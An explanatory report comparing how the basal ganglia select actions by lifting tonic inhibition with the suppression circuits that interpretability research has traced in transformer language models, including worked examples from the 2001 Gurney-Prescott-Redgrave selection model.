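# Action selection by disinhibition in the basal ganglia, compared with suppression circuits in language models

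## The selection problem in brains and in language models

The basal ganglia are a group of nuclei, or clusters of nerve cells, at the base of the forebrain and the top of the midbrain in vertebrates. They have strong connections with the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. In an influential family of models, the basal ganglia select which of several possible actions goes ahead. According to these models, they continuously suppress every candidate action and let one through by lifting the suppression on that action alone.

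Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, also contain parts that suppress other parts, and researchers have traced a few of these in detail. In both brains and language models, suppression helps to select one output from many. But the similarity may turn out to be mostly in the vocabulary, because suppression can work in quite different ways.

### One body, one next word

A selection problem arises when several systems need the same limited resource at the same time. *The Basal Ganglia* (Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney, 1999) illustrates it with a simplified animal that can feed, drink or escape, but has only one set of muscles and so can do only one of these at a time. A compromise is usually worthless, because walking to a point midway between food and water gets the animal neither. If the animal is low on energy and food is in view, it should eat. If thirst becomes more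 pressing, it should switch to drinking. Even a faint sign of a predator should make it stop either one and escape.

The strength of each competitor's claim is its salience. Salience depends on external cues, such as the sight of food, and on internal states, such as energy reserves. It also changes as the animal acts, as when eating reduces hunger. Redgrave and colleagues expected evolution to fix part of the weighting and experience to adjust the rest. They also extended the selection problem beyond muscles to limited cognitive resources.

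A mechanism that compares drives as different as hunger and fear needs a common currency, a single scale on which it can rank both. In the theory, that scale is salience. *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia* (Prescott, Montes González and colleagues, 2024) states that the selector needs information only about how salient an option is, not about what the option is.

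The next token is a bottleneck for a language model, roughly as the body is for an animal. The model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and hundreds or thousands of its internal components affect which token comes next. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model could copy either name, but the sentence has room for only one.

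The parallel is loose in at least one respect. An animal can't divide its body among competing actions, but a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary before it emits one, so a losing candidate keeps some chance of being the output. Wang and colleagues ran over 100,000 of these sentences through GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, yet the right name's probability averaged only 49%, with the rest spread over other tokens.

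### Excitation, inhibition and the double negative

Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. Excitatory neurons make the cells they contact more likely to fire, and inhibitory neurons make them less likely to. Some neurons fire steadily even without a particular trigger, which is called tonic firing. The output neurons of the basal ganglia are inhibitory and fire tonically, typically at about 30 spikes per second in rodents and 60 in primates (Humphries, 2025, *The Computational Bottleneck of Basal Ganglia Output*). Their targets are therefore under tonic inhibition, which continues unless something reduces it.

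Disinhibition means releasing a target by inhibiting whatever inhibits it. It works much like releasing the handbrake of a car parked on a hill. The car rolls without a push because gravity was already pulling it downhill. On level ground, releasing the brake would not move the car.

As the level-ground case shows, disinhibition only lets its target respond to some other drive, whereas excitation drives the target itself. *Cognitive-motor interactions of the basal ganglia in development* describes activity in the input region of the basal ganglia as enabling a movement, whereas an excitatory connection would directly cause it.

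In the selection models, the basal ganglia inhibit every action by default and select one by releasing it from inhibition. Prescott and colleagues add that inhibition of the other actions stays the same or increases. Humphries, who works on these models and co-authored the 2024 paper, doubts that disinhibition can be a complete account, partly because the output neurons often fire faster during behaviour as well as slower.

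Disinhibition is also common elsewhere in the brain. *Disinhibition Is an Essential Network Motif* describes the general pattern as two inhibitory cells in series ahead of an excitatory one, and gives an example from the prefrontal cortex involved in the response to social fear. Finding this pattern in a circuit is therefore weak evidence that the circuit performs selection. To tell whether it does, one also has to know what else the inhibitory cells are connected to and whether they compare anything.

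### How a transformer arrives at a token

Most large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text in a stack of layers. The model splits its input into tokens and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers, which the layers then update one after another. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current position, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all.

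An attention head has two separable parts. One gives each earlier token a weight, and the other determines what information to copy from each token. The head's output is the weighted sum of the copied information, so a token with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing.

Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, define it as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. The stream does no processing itself. Because later layers read from it and add to it, Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare it to a shared memory. The heads within a layer run in parallel and add to the stream independently.

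At the top of the stack the model converts the final state of the stream into one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are logits. A function called softmax then turns them into probabilities. Because the conversion from stream to logits is linear, it can be carried out on each part of the sum separately, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, show. For any candidate token *w*:

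logit(*w*) = contribution of the original vector + contributions of all attention heads + contributions of all feed-forward blocks

This description is slightly idealised, because models such as GPT-2 Small rescale the stream just before the last step by an amount that depends on everything in it. For this reason, *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) calls the map to logits approximately linear.

Contributions to a logit can be negative. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) uses the example "All's fair in love and". The model should continue with "war", but some components tend to repeat a word that has just appeared, in this case "love". Suppose, with invented numbers, that these components raise the logit of "love" to 3, while the logit of "war" is 2. If a later head adds −2 to the logit of "love", it falls to 1 and "war" becomes the more likely word. If these were the only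 two words in the vocabulary, the probability of "love" would drop from about 73% to about 27%.

The original 3 is still in the sum; another component outweighed it rather than blocking it. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so subtracting 2 from the logit for "love" has the same effect as adding 2 to the logit for every other word. At this level there is no sharp line between suppressing one candidate and supporting all the rest.

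A component can also make a negative contribution by erasing earlier information, without competing with other components. Elhage and colleagues noted that the residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are components writing to it, and found hints that some components clear space by reading information and writing back its negative. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) presents a case in a four-layer transformer and shows that it can mislead anyone who measures each component's contribution directly at the logits. An early component may seem to support a token strongly even though a later one has erased what it wrote. The later component then appears to oppose the token, when it may only be freeing space.

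Heads and blocks are also rather coarse units. Many researchers prefer to work with features, patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to concepts a person can recognise, though the definition is not settled. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found that features for Texas were active as an intermediate step before the model answered "Austin". When they turned those features down and turned up features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

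Researchers often study a component by ablating it, or removing it to see what changes. The simplest way is to set the component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the usual level of the signal, so they replaced the output with its average over other sentences. They also found heads that copied a name only after the heads that normally do so had been ablated, so a small effect from an ablation does not prove that the component had a small role.

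### Three things called suppression

Interpretability researchers use "suppression" and "inhibition" for mechanisms that have little in common beyond a loser.

One method is to subtract from a rival's score, as in the "love" and "war" example. The head that McDougall and colleagues studied in GPT-2 Small detects when the model is about to repeat an earlier token, attends to that token and lowers its logit. The components that favour repetition still raise the logit. This is a form of outvoting, in which components add to or subtract from each token's total and the token with the largest total wins.

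A component can also suppress a rival by gating, which scales down the rival's signal at its source instead of opposing it later. In the sentence about Mary and John, Wang and colleagues identified Name Mover Heads, which copy names into the output, and an earlier group called S-Inhibition Heads, where "S" stands for the subject of the sentence, here John. The S-Inhibition Heads alter the signal that determines where the Name Mover Heads attend, steering them away from John. John's name gets little support because the Name Mover Heads copy little of it.

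Removing a subtracting head stops it from cancelling the support already in the sum for its target, whereas removing the S-Inhibition Heads changes where the downstream heads attend and therefore what they write. The circuit for this task contains both kinds of head, since Wang and colleagues also found heads that attend to the correct name and subtract from the support for it.

Claude 3.5 Haiku also appears to select some responses by switching off a default. When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name the model has not learned, it outputs an apology and a statement that it cannot find out. Lindsey and colleagues traced this to a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active for any user question unless something inhibits them. For Michael Jordan, features that represent a known person or a known answer inhibit this group, and the model outputs "Basketball". Artificially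 boosting the known-answer features in the Batkin case made the model name a sport more or less at random.

Of the mechanisms found so far in language models, this one looks most like disinhibition in the basal ganglia, because refusal is on by default and recognition turns it off. It is too early to call the two the same, since inhibition in the basal ganglia prevents movement altogether, whereas a default refusal might only be a strong competing response that wins until something weakens it. The method also has limits, as Lindsey and colleagues use an approximate copy of the model built from features and report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

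### Selector or competition

These mechanisms reflect two broad ways of solving a selection problem. A central selector is one shared mechanism that receives a signal from every competitor, compares the signals and controls which of them gets through. In distributed competition, no shared mechanism does the comparing, and the outcome emerges from competitors that directly inhibit or outweigh one another. Redgrave and colleagues proposed that the basal ganglia are a central selector, but thought it likely that much of the selection elsewhere in the brain is distributed.

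The main question for transformers is whether they have a central selector or are better described as many components with opposing effects. Every component adds to a shared total, the residual stream, which suggests that selection works by summing competing contributions. But some components control what others can contribute, and every candidate token passes through a single softmax at the end. Either of these might amount to a central selector.

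The question matters in practice when an agent has several values that can conflict. For example, a user might show a bad poem to an assistant that has learned to be both honest and kind. If a central selector chooses between the two values, one governs the reply and the other leaves little or no trace in it, and a fault in the selector could distort how the assistant handles every other conflict. If the reply instead depends on the combined influence of all the values, both shape it, and several weak considerations can together outweigh a strong one, but there may be no single place where an engineer could look to find which value has the most influence.

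## Central selection and mutual inhibition compared

Before turning to the anatomy of the basal ganglia, Redgrave and colleagues compared three ways to connect competing systems so that only one controls the muscles: layers with a fixed order of priority, mutual inhibition and a central selector. The differences can be illustrated with the simplified animal that can feed, drink or escape. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the salience of feeding is 0.6, drinking 0.5 and escape 0.1, and then a predator's shadow raises escape to 0.9.

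### Three ways to settle one conflict

The fixed-priority design comes from robotics. Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, built a controller out of layers that each added a kind of behaviour. The bottom layer kept the robot from touching things, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. He called this a subsumption architecture, because a higher layer can take over the role of a lower one. It does so through two kinds of wire, one that blocks a module's output for a set time and one that replaces a module's usual input with a different signal. Lower layers cannot do the same to higher ones, so the designer settles the order of priority in advance.

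An animal built this way would need escape in the top layer, with, say, drinking below it and feeding at the bottom. When the shadow appears, escape suppresses the other two without any comparison of salience. Until then the animal drinks, even though feeding is more salient. Swapping the two lower layers would make it feed even when drinking was more salient. Redgrave and colleagues, citing later work by Brooks, add that a good order becomes harder to find as the system grows.

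Fixed priority suits emergencies better. Prescott (2007), in *Forced Moves or Good Tricks in Design Space?*, describes the Mauthner cells, giant neurons in the brainstem of most fish and some amphibians. A fish without these cells still makes its escape turn, though the turn may be slightly weaker or later. This suggests that the cells' main role is to suppress competing behaviours quickly.

Under mutual inhibition, each competitor has an inhibitory link to every other competitor and an excitatory link to the muscles. Suppose each competitor's activity drifts towards its own salience minus the summed activity of its rivals, and can't fall below zero. At the start, feeding receives 0.6 of inhibition (0.5 from drinking and 0.1 from escape), drinking receives 0.7 and escape 1.1. Only feeding has enough salience to match the inhibition it receives. As drinking and escape fade, they inhibit feeding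 less, and the network settles with feeding active at 0.6 and the others at zero. When the shadow raises escape's salience to 0.9, this exceeds the 0.6 of inhibition from feeding, so escape becomes active and shuts feeding down. No part of the network compares all three, so researchers often call this kind of selection emergent.

With a central selector, feeding, drinking and escape don't need connections to one another. Each sends its salience to a shared switch, which supports the action with the highest salience and inhibits the rest. The switch selects feeding at first and escape once the shadow appears. Mutual inhibition selects the same actions, so the case for a central selector must depend on some other difference between the two designs.

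### Counting the links

Redgrave and colleagues' first argument is about wiring. It comes from Snaith and Holland's *An investigation of two mediation strategies suitable for behavioural control* (1990), which followed earlier work by McFarland on animal motivation. Mutual inhibition among *n* competitors takes *n*(*n* − 1) links, because each competitor inhibits the *n* − 1 others. A central selector takes 2*n* links, one from each competitor and one back to it.

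| Competitors | Mutual inhibition, *n*(*n* − 1) | Central selector, 2*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 90 | 20 |
| 11 | 110 | 22 |

The three-way animal therefore needs as many links with a central selector as with mutual inhibition, and with two competitors mutual inhibition needs fewer. One of Prescott's examples of mutual inhibition in vertebrates has two competitors. A group of neurons active in sleep and a group active in waking inhibit each other, and together they switch the brain between the two states. Beyond three competitors, a central selector needs fewer links, and the difference grows quickly. An eleventh competitor adds 20 links under mutual inhibition, one to and one from each of the existing ten, but only 2 with a central selector.

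The arithmetic is correct, but it favours a central selector only under certain conditions. One is that the brain can support only a limited number of links. Redgrave and colleagues cite the energy that neural activity consumes, and Prescott adds a geometrical limit identified by Ringo, that brains cannot keep the same density of connections between distant areas as they get larger. These limits seem to apply to competitors spread from the brainstem to the cortex, but they would matter much less for a few neighbouring groups of cells.

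The count also assumes that everything competes with everything else. Redgrave and colleagues point out that most people can walk and chew gum at the same time, because the two use different muscles. They also expect a hierarchy, in which the choice of a general goal limits which actions compete to serve it. Twelve competitors in a single pool need 132 links under mutual inhibition and 24 with a central selector. If they form three groups of four, and the groups also compete with one another, mutual inhibition needs 42 links. A selector for each group and one more for the groups need 30, so the saving from using selectors falls from 108 links to 12.

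The figure of 2*n* also leaves out the links inside the selector, which still has to compare its inputs. Redgrave and colleagues suggest that the basal ganglia do this partly by mutual inhibition among their own cells. If that internal network were fully connected, ten competitors would need 90 links inside the selector and 20 outside, for a total of 110, compared with 90 without a selector. The brain would then save only on the length of its wiring, by replacing 90 long links with 90 short ones. That saving may well be worthwhile, but it is a weaker advantage than the table suggests.

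Competition without a separate selector also doesn't require pairwise links. In *Winner-Take-All Networks of O(N) Complexity*, Lazzaro, Ryckebusch and colleagues built electronic circuits in which each cell puts current onto one shared wire and responds to that wire's voltage. The cell with the largest input stays active, and the outputs of clearly weaker ones fall to about zero. The wire's length grows only in proportion to the number of cells. Versions with over 170 inputs worked, whereas full mutual inhibition among 170 competitors would take 28,730 links. According to a later analysis by Maass, such circuits need only two transistors per input to compute an approximate version of winner-take-all.

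Nervous systems could do something similar. *Decision-making and action selection in insects* (Barron, Gurney and colleagues, 2015) describes models with pooled inhibition, in which the competitors excite a shared group of neurons that inhibits them all. It is hard to say whether such a pool, or the common wire, counts as a central selector. Both receive signals from every competitor and act back on all of them, but in the electronic circuit the competing cells do part of the comparing themselves. The three-way classification in the 1999 paper has no clear place for this arrangement.

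### When everything writes to one sum

The wiring argument is much weaker in a transformer because the residual stream already reduces the number of connections needed, without selecting between components. Linking every pair of GPT-2 Small's 156 components (144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward blocks) in both directions would take 24,180 connections. But each component only has to read from the residual stream and write to it, which takes 312 connections, the same number a central selector would need.

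It also lets components influence one another as if they had direct links. *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a set of notes on the paper by Elhage and colleagues, describes the "virtual weights" between two layers, which are calculated by multiplying the output weights of one by the input weights of the other. A later head can therefore respond to an earlier one, or oppose it. But a head in layer 3 cannot respond to a head in layer 9 while the model is still computing the same token. Mutual inhibition in the strict sense needs signals to go both ways, so it can't happen between layers within that computation.

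Components of a transformer add their outputs to a shared stream, so those that write to overlapping directions can interfere with each other. Some overlap is hard to avoid. In GPT-2 Small the stream has 768 dimensions, but each of the 144 heads can write along 64 directions, for a total of 9,216 from the heads alone. Limiting what some components write might therefore be useful, but this isn't a reason to expect one shared selector. If a transformer has one, the need to save wiring is unlikely to be the explanation.

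### Selection as a separate module

Redgrave and colleagues' second argument is that a modular system, one built from separable parts, is easier to improve. If separate parts handle choosing an action, perceiving food and moving the jaw, evolution can change one without disturbing the others. In a network where selection is emergent, a change that improves chewing might also alter how readily the animal stops eating to drink. They think modularity matters about as much for evolved systems as for engineered ones.

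The comparison depends on whether selection is a separable function. Prescott addresses this with experiments by Koopowitz and Keenan on a marine flatworm, *Notoplana*. When food touches the rear edge of an intact worm, the worm turns, grabs the food with its front edge and passes it to its mouth. It stops after a few large items. A worm without a brain never makes the turn. It still moves food to its mouth along the underside of its body, and keeps doing so when its gut is full. The brain had been holding back this local feeding response. Prescott takes this as support for the idea that brains first evolved to select actions. But removing the brain also removed the coordinated turn, so the worm's brain does more than select.

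Other animals select actions with much less separation. The sea anemone *Actinia* produces feeding and escape from the same nerve net, using impulses at different frequencies. Redgrave and colleagues mention invertebrate circuits in which a small change of input switches the same cells from one behaviour to another. In these circuits, they note, researchers can't easily tell the parts that switch from the parts that produce the movement. So modularity may be useful, but a nervous system can select actions without it, at least when it has few to choose from.

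Brooks built modular robots without a central selector. He debugged each layer, left it unchanged and added the next one on top, and he concluded that a mobile robot needs no central control module. However, his robots could not reorder their priorities when circumstances changed. The modularity argument therefore favours a central selector mainly for animals whose priorities shift. For that reason, Prescott, Redgrave and Gurney (1999) draw a mixed conclusion in *Layered control architectures in robots and vertebrates*. They find subsumption-like layers in the rat's defensive reactions, but argue that vertebrates also have a specialised selector.

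Redgrave and colleagues expected much of the brain's selection to be distributed, and limited their own proposal to conflicts between systems that lie far apart. Prescott points out that infant rats can switch between basic behaviours before their basal ganglia have developed. He suggests that the medial reticular formation, a region in the core of the brainstem, makes this possible. In the model he describes, clusters of neurons in this region represent parts of an action. The clusters excite one another, and inhibition acts within each cluster. He regards this as different from both a central switch and ordinary mutual inhibition. The neuroscientist Paul Cisek goes further and treats decisions as a distributed consensus among many brain regions.

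### What a selector has to do

Redgrave and colleagues also list what any good selector should achieve. Clean switching means that a competitor with even a slight lead wins quickly and decisively. Absence of distortion means that the losers, which may still be active, don't interfere with the winning action. If thirst pulls an animal's head towards water while it is eating, the animal has selected feeding, but with distortion. A winner-take-all mechanism, in which the strongest competitor inhibits the rest, can provide both clean switching and absence of distortion.

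Selecting the strongest competitor does not automatically make behaviour persist. In the example above, eating lowers hunger, and the animal switches to drinking as soon as the salience of feeding drops below 0.5. A few sips later, thirst has dropped below hunger and the animal switches back. Redgrave and colleagues call this dithering, and suggest preventing it with positive feedback that adds to the current winner's support. Stronger mutual inhibition has much the same effect. If each inhibitory link carried 1.2 times the sender's activity, drinking at 0.5 could not take over until feeding had fallen below about 0.42. The animal would then keep eating for a while after drinking became the stronger competitor, so some persistence means sometimes not choosing the strongest competitor. The circuit of Lazzaro and colleagues has no hysteresis, meaning that the previous winner gets no advantage.

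The last requirement is a common currency that lets a central selector compare options. A new competitor needs two links and a salience set on the same scale as all the others. That scale has to let grooming, for example, win sometimes, even though it rarely looks urgent. Mutual inhibition depends less on a single scale because each link can have its own strength. In principle, feeding could dominate drinking, drinking dominate grooming, and grooming dominate feeding. A selector that ranks everything on one scale can't reproduce that cycle unless each option's salience changes with the rivals present.

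Good performance on these requirements would not reveal a circuit's architecture. Barron and colleagues compare models of decisions in which groups of neurons accumulate evidence for rival options until one group reaches a threshold. Three of the models link the groups through mutual inhibition, pooled inhibition, or feed-forward inhibition, in which evidence for one option directly inhibits the group for the other. With suitable settings, simplified versions of all three reduce to approximately the same mathematical model, which accumulates the difference in evidence between the options. Two brains could therefore be wired differently and still show very similar speed and accuracy.

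### Outvoting

The 1999 paper does not list outvoting as a separate architecture. Outvoting resembles mutual inhibition because no dedicated part compares the options. But under mutual inhibition the competitors act on each other, so silencing drinking lets feeding become more active. In pure outvoting they affect only the total for each option. Suppose hunger adds 0.6 to feeding, while thirst adds 0.5 to drinking and hot weather adds another 0.2. Drinking wins by 0.7 to 0.6. Without the hot weather, feeding wins by 0.6 to 0.5, although hunger and thirst contribute the same amounts as before.

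Adding up influences can also produce a result that satisfies none of them. Brooks's robot used fixed priorities elsewhere, but one of its modules treated each obstacle as a repelling force and the goal as an attracting one, and summed them to get a direction. When faulty sonar readings led the robot to pick a goal behind a wall, the forces nearly cancelled and the robot stood still. Another module detected that it was idle and started a search for a new goal. Summing the forces is strictly blending, because the robot moves along the sum instead of choosing the option with the largest total. A language model that adds up scores for separate words avoids this failure because it outputs a single word, such as "love" or "war", instead of a blend.

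Robotics researchers also disagree about whether to let every influence count. *Hierarchy and sequence vs full parallelism in action selection* compares a design that uses all available information with one that uses only part of it at a time. The fully informed design had performed best in earlier simulations, but the paper argues that handling so much information makes a system too complex, and that a selective hierarchy is preferable.

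### Four tests

Different architectures can produce the same behaviour, so telling them apart requires examining and intervening on their connections. As a set, the following four tests are this report's own and do not come from the papers above.

1. **Do all competitors feed one shared component that acts back on all of them?** A central selector passes, and so does pooled inhibition. Mutual inhibition fails because its links run directly from rival to rival. In outvoting every competitor contributes to the totals, but a total that only adds things up does nothing to the competitors, so outvoting fails as well.

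2. **Can an experimenter remove that component and leave the competitors intact?** This tests for modularity. The flatworm's brain comes close to passing, since the local feeding response survived without it. The electronic circuit does not pass, because the transistors that compare the inputs belong to the competing cells.

3. **Does suppression close a route, or only subtract from a total?** One way to find out is to strengthen the loser. If a component subtracts 2 from a signal of 3, it leaves 1, and doubling the signal to 6 leaves 4, so a strong enough signal gets through. If the component multiplies the signal by zero, doubling it changes nothing. There are intermediate cases, such as a component that multiplies the signal by 0.1 and so narrows the route without closing it.

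4. **Is a channel shut by default, so that lifting inhibition is enough to release it?** The experimenter has to remove the inhibition without adding any drive, and see whether the action follows. The basal ganglia models predict that it will, provided some drive is already waiting. A central selector need not work this way, since it could leave every channel open and close the losers only when a conflict arises. In Brooks's robot the lower layers run freely until a higher one interrupts them, so their channels are open by default even though the interruption closes them completely.

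## How the basal ganglia release an action by lifting inhibition

Whether the basal ganglia could select actions by disinhibition depends on which of their cells are excitatory, which are inhibitory, and where each group sends its signals.

### The circuit, link by link

Signals enter the basal ganglia through the striatum, the main input nucleus, and the much smaller subthalamic nucleus. Redgrave and colleagues report that both receive excitatory input from nearly all of the cortex, parts of the thalamus (a relay deep in the brain), the amygdala and the hippocampus. Much of this input arrives through thin side branches of fibres that continue to motor regions. The striatum therefore seems to receive a copy of a command, while the original goes directly towards the muscles and supplies the excitation that disinhibition needs to produce an action.

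The copy also has to carry the command's salience. Redgrave and colleagues borrow a proposal by Koechlin and Burnod that a group of neurons encodes a signal's meaning in its pattern of firing and the signal's salience in the overall intensity of firing. Some recordings from monkey motor cortex fit this proposal, because the strength of the population's activity affected when the animal moved rather than where.

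Over 90% of the neurons in the striatum are inhibitory cells that project to other nuclei. They fall into two groups, D1 cells and D2 cells, named after the type of dopamine receptor that each mainly carries. D1 cells project to the output nuclei, which are the internal segment of the globus pallidus and a part of the substantia nigra. D2 cells project to the external segment of the globus pallidus, or external pallidum. These are the main links:

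| From | To | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cortex | Striatum (D1 and D2 cells) | Excites |
| Cortex | Subthalamic nucleus | Excites |
| Striatal D1 cells | Output nuclei | Inhibits |
| Striatal D2 cells | External pallidum | Inhibits |
| External pallidum | Subthalamic nucleus, output nuclei | Inhibits |
| Subthalamic nucleus | External pallidum, output nuclei | Excites |
| Output nuclei | Thalamus, brainstem | Inhibits |
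| Thalamus | Cortex | Excites |

The brainstem targets include the superior colliculus, which turns the eyes and head towards things.

Activity at the start of a route helps the target fire if the route has an even number of inhibitory links, and suppresses the target if the number is odd. The direct route runs from the cortex through D1 cells and the output nuclei to the target. It has two inhibitory links, so it releases the target. The indirect route runs from the cortex through D2 cells, the external pallidum, the subthalamic nucleus and the output nuclei to the target. It has three inhibitory links, so it adds to the suppression. A shorter version, in which the external pallidum acts directly on the output nuclei, also has three. The hyperdirect route skips the striatum and runs from the cortex through the subthalamic nucleus and the output nuclei to the target. Only its last link is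 inhibitory, so it also suppresses the target.

The routes also differ in how widely they spread. *Selection of cortical dynamics for motor behaviour by the basal ganglia* (Mannella and Baldassarre, 2015) describes the projections from the striatum as running in parallel, largely separate channels, whereas those from the subthalamic nucleus fan out across the output nuclei and the external pallidum. Some behavioural evidence supports separate channels in the striatum. Different parts of the body have their own regions there, and damage to one region impairs tasks that use the corresponding body part.

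### Silence in the nigra, firing in the colliculus

In the 1980s the neurophysiologists Chevalier and Deniau showed in anaesthetised rats that the direct route lifts inhibition. They injected glutamate, an excitatory transmitter, into the striatum, and cells in the substantia nigra that had been firing steadily stopped. While these cells were silent, cells in the superior colliculus and in a part of the thalamus that projects to motor areas of the cortex fired vigorously.

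These recordings made disinhibition the standard account of how the striatum affects movement. They are weaker evidence for selection, because an anaesthetised rat is not choosing between actions, and an injection excites many striatal cells at once, probably more uniformly than any natural command would. The recordings showed that striatal activity can lift inhibition, but not how the brain lifts it for one action while maintaining it for others.

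### Release at the centre, suppression around it

In a 1996 review, the neurologist Jonathan Mink proposed how the basal ganglia release one movement while suppressing others. Cells in the striatum inhibit the small group of output cells that hold back the wanted movement, which releases it. At the same time, the subthalamic nucleus excites output cells widely, which strengthens the inhibition of competing movements.

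The hyperdirect route is faster than the route through the striatum, so a new command first produces a brief, widespread rise in output and then a focused fall. Redgrave and colleagues, drawing on Mink, suggest that the early rise interrupts whatever the animal is doing, so that the new action doesn't have to compete with one already under way.

Mink's idea explains how a single command could release one movement and suppress its neighbours. When several commands are active together, each excites the subthalamic nucleus and sends its own focused inhibition, so a calculation is needed to work out which of them will release its movement.

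### The model of 2001

Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave (2001), in *A computational model of action selection in the basal ganglia*, modeled the circuit as a network of simple units. Each nucleus has one unit per channel, representing the group of neurons that handles one action, except the striatum, which has two per channel, one for the D1 cells and one for the D2 cells. Salience enters as a single number per channel. The paper also regrouped the direct and indirect pathways into a selection pathway, in which the D1 cells and the subthalamic nucleus act together on the output nuclei, and a control pathway through the external pallidum, which regulates the selection pathway.

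Suryanarayana, Hellgren Kotaleski and colleagues (2019), in *Roles for globus pallidus externa revealed in a computational model*, restate the equations. Every unit is a leaky integrator, meaning that its activity *a* drifts towards its total input *u* at a rate set by a constant *k*:

d*a*/d*t* = −*k*(*a* − *u*)

When the input holds steady, *a* settles at *u*. The unit's output is then

*y* = L(*a* − ε)

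where ε is a threshold and L is a limiter. L turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1, and leaves values in between unchanged. The output is therefore made of straight-line pieces: flat, then rising with a slope of 1, then flat again.

In the striatum the threshold ε is 0.2, so weak inputs have no effect. In the other nuclei it is negative, between −0.2 and −0.25, so those units are active even without input, which is how the model produces tonic inhibition.

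Let *s* be the salience of a channel, and let λ stand for the level of dopamine, which strengthens the input to D1 cells and weakens the input to D2 cells. Once the network has settled, each channel obeys five equations:

- D1 cells: *d*₁ = L((1 + λ)*s* − 0.2)
- D2 cells: *d*₂ = L((1 − λ)*s* − 0.2)
- Subthalamic nucleus: *t* = L(*s* − *g* + 0.25)
- External pallidum: *g* = L(0.8*T* − *d*₂ + 0.2)
- Output nuclei: *y* = L(0.9*T* − *d*₁ − 0.3*g* + 0.2)

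*T* is the sum of *t* over all channels. The thresholds and most of the weights come from Suryanarayana and colleagues. The weights on the two links out of the external pallidum, 1 and 0.3, are illustrative.

In the last equation, every channel receives the same excitation, 0.9*T*, to which all the competing channels contribute. But each channel's inhibition, *d*₁, comes only from its own D1 cells. A channel is released when this inhibition outweighs the shared excitation.

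The animal that can feed, drink or escape shows how this works out. With λ at 0.2, the equations give these outputs, where a higher number means stronger inhibition of the action:

| Salience | Feeding | Drinking | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three at 0 | 0.169 | 0.169 | 0.169 |
| Feeding 0.6, the others 0 | 0.045 | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| Feeding 0.6, drinking 0.5, escape 0.1 | 0.130 | 0.226 | 0.566 |
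| Feeding 0.6, drinking 0.5, escape 0.9 | 0.315 | 0.411 | 0.027 |

At rest, all three actions are under the same moderate inhibition. When only feeding is salient, inhibition of feeding drops to about a quarter of the resting level, and inhibition of the other two actions nearly triples. Thirst then raises the shared excitation, so inhibition of feeding rises most of the way back to the resting level, although hunger hasn't changed. When the predator's shadow appears, the basal ganglia release escape, and feeding becomes more inhibited than it was at rest.

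No channel in this network directly inhibits another. Redgrave and colleagues had expected the basal ganglia to compare competitors partly through mutual inhibition among their own cells, but the 2001 model does not need it because each competitor affects all the others through the total *T*. This mechanism is closer to the pooled inhibition in some models of insect decisions, except that here the pool is excitatory and acts on inhibitory cells.

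### What the external pallidum adds

Without the external pallidum, the shared total *T* would grow with the number of competing channels. If each competitor had a salience of 0.5, it would add 0.75 to *T*, so two competitors would bring *T* to 1.5 and ten would bring it to 7.5. A channel's own D1 cells can supply at most 1 unit of inhibition, so with ten competitors no action could be released, however urgent.

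The external pallidum prevents this by negative feedback. Subthalamic activity excites it, and it inhibits the subthalamic nucleus in return. If *n* channels all have a salience of 0.5, and λ is 0.2, the equations for *t* and *g* combine to give

*T* = 0.75*n* / (1 + 0.8*n*)

which is about 0.58 for two competitors and 0.83 for ten, and never exceeds 0.94. A channel with a salience of 1 could still bring its output to zero against nine rivals at 0.5. Prescott and colleagues regard this adjustment to the number of competitors as one of the main things that the 2001 model added to earlier accounts of selection by disinhibition.

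Suryanarayana and colleagues note that about three-quarters of the cells in the real external pallidum project onwards as the model assumes. About a fifth, the arkypallidal cells, send their long-range fibres only back to the striatum. Adding these cells and further links within the pallidum improved the model's selections. They also found that when salience was already very high, increasing it further could raise a channel's output instead of lowering it, which helped to prevent two strong competitors from both being selected.

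How well the 2001 model selects actions depends on how success is defined. Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave (1998), in *The Basal Ganglia viewed as an Action Selection Device*, had presented an early version as capable of clean switching. Suryanarayana and colleagues later compared the 2001 model with an ideal selector that always picks a single winner. They tested 121 pairs of saliences and counted an action as selected only if its inhibitory output fell to zero. At the best dopamine level, the model matched the ideal selector in about 65% of cases.

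### From output to movement

The 2001 model ends at the output nuclei. To turn their activity into behaviour, one needs a rule for what the inhibition does to its target. Prescott and colleagues used a robot version with a gating signal *e* for each channel:

*e* = L(1 − *y*/*c*)

Here *y* is the channel's output and *c* is the tonic level, the output when no channel has any salience. The limiter keeps *e* between 0 and 1. If *c* is 0.20 and a channel's output falls to 0.05, then *e* is 1 − 0.25, or 0.75, and the gate is three-quarters open. If the output rises to 0.25, the formula gives −0.25, which the limiter raises to 0, and the gate is shut, as it is for any output at or above the tonic level.

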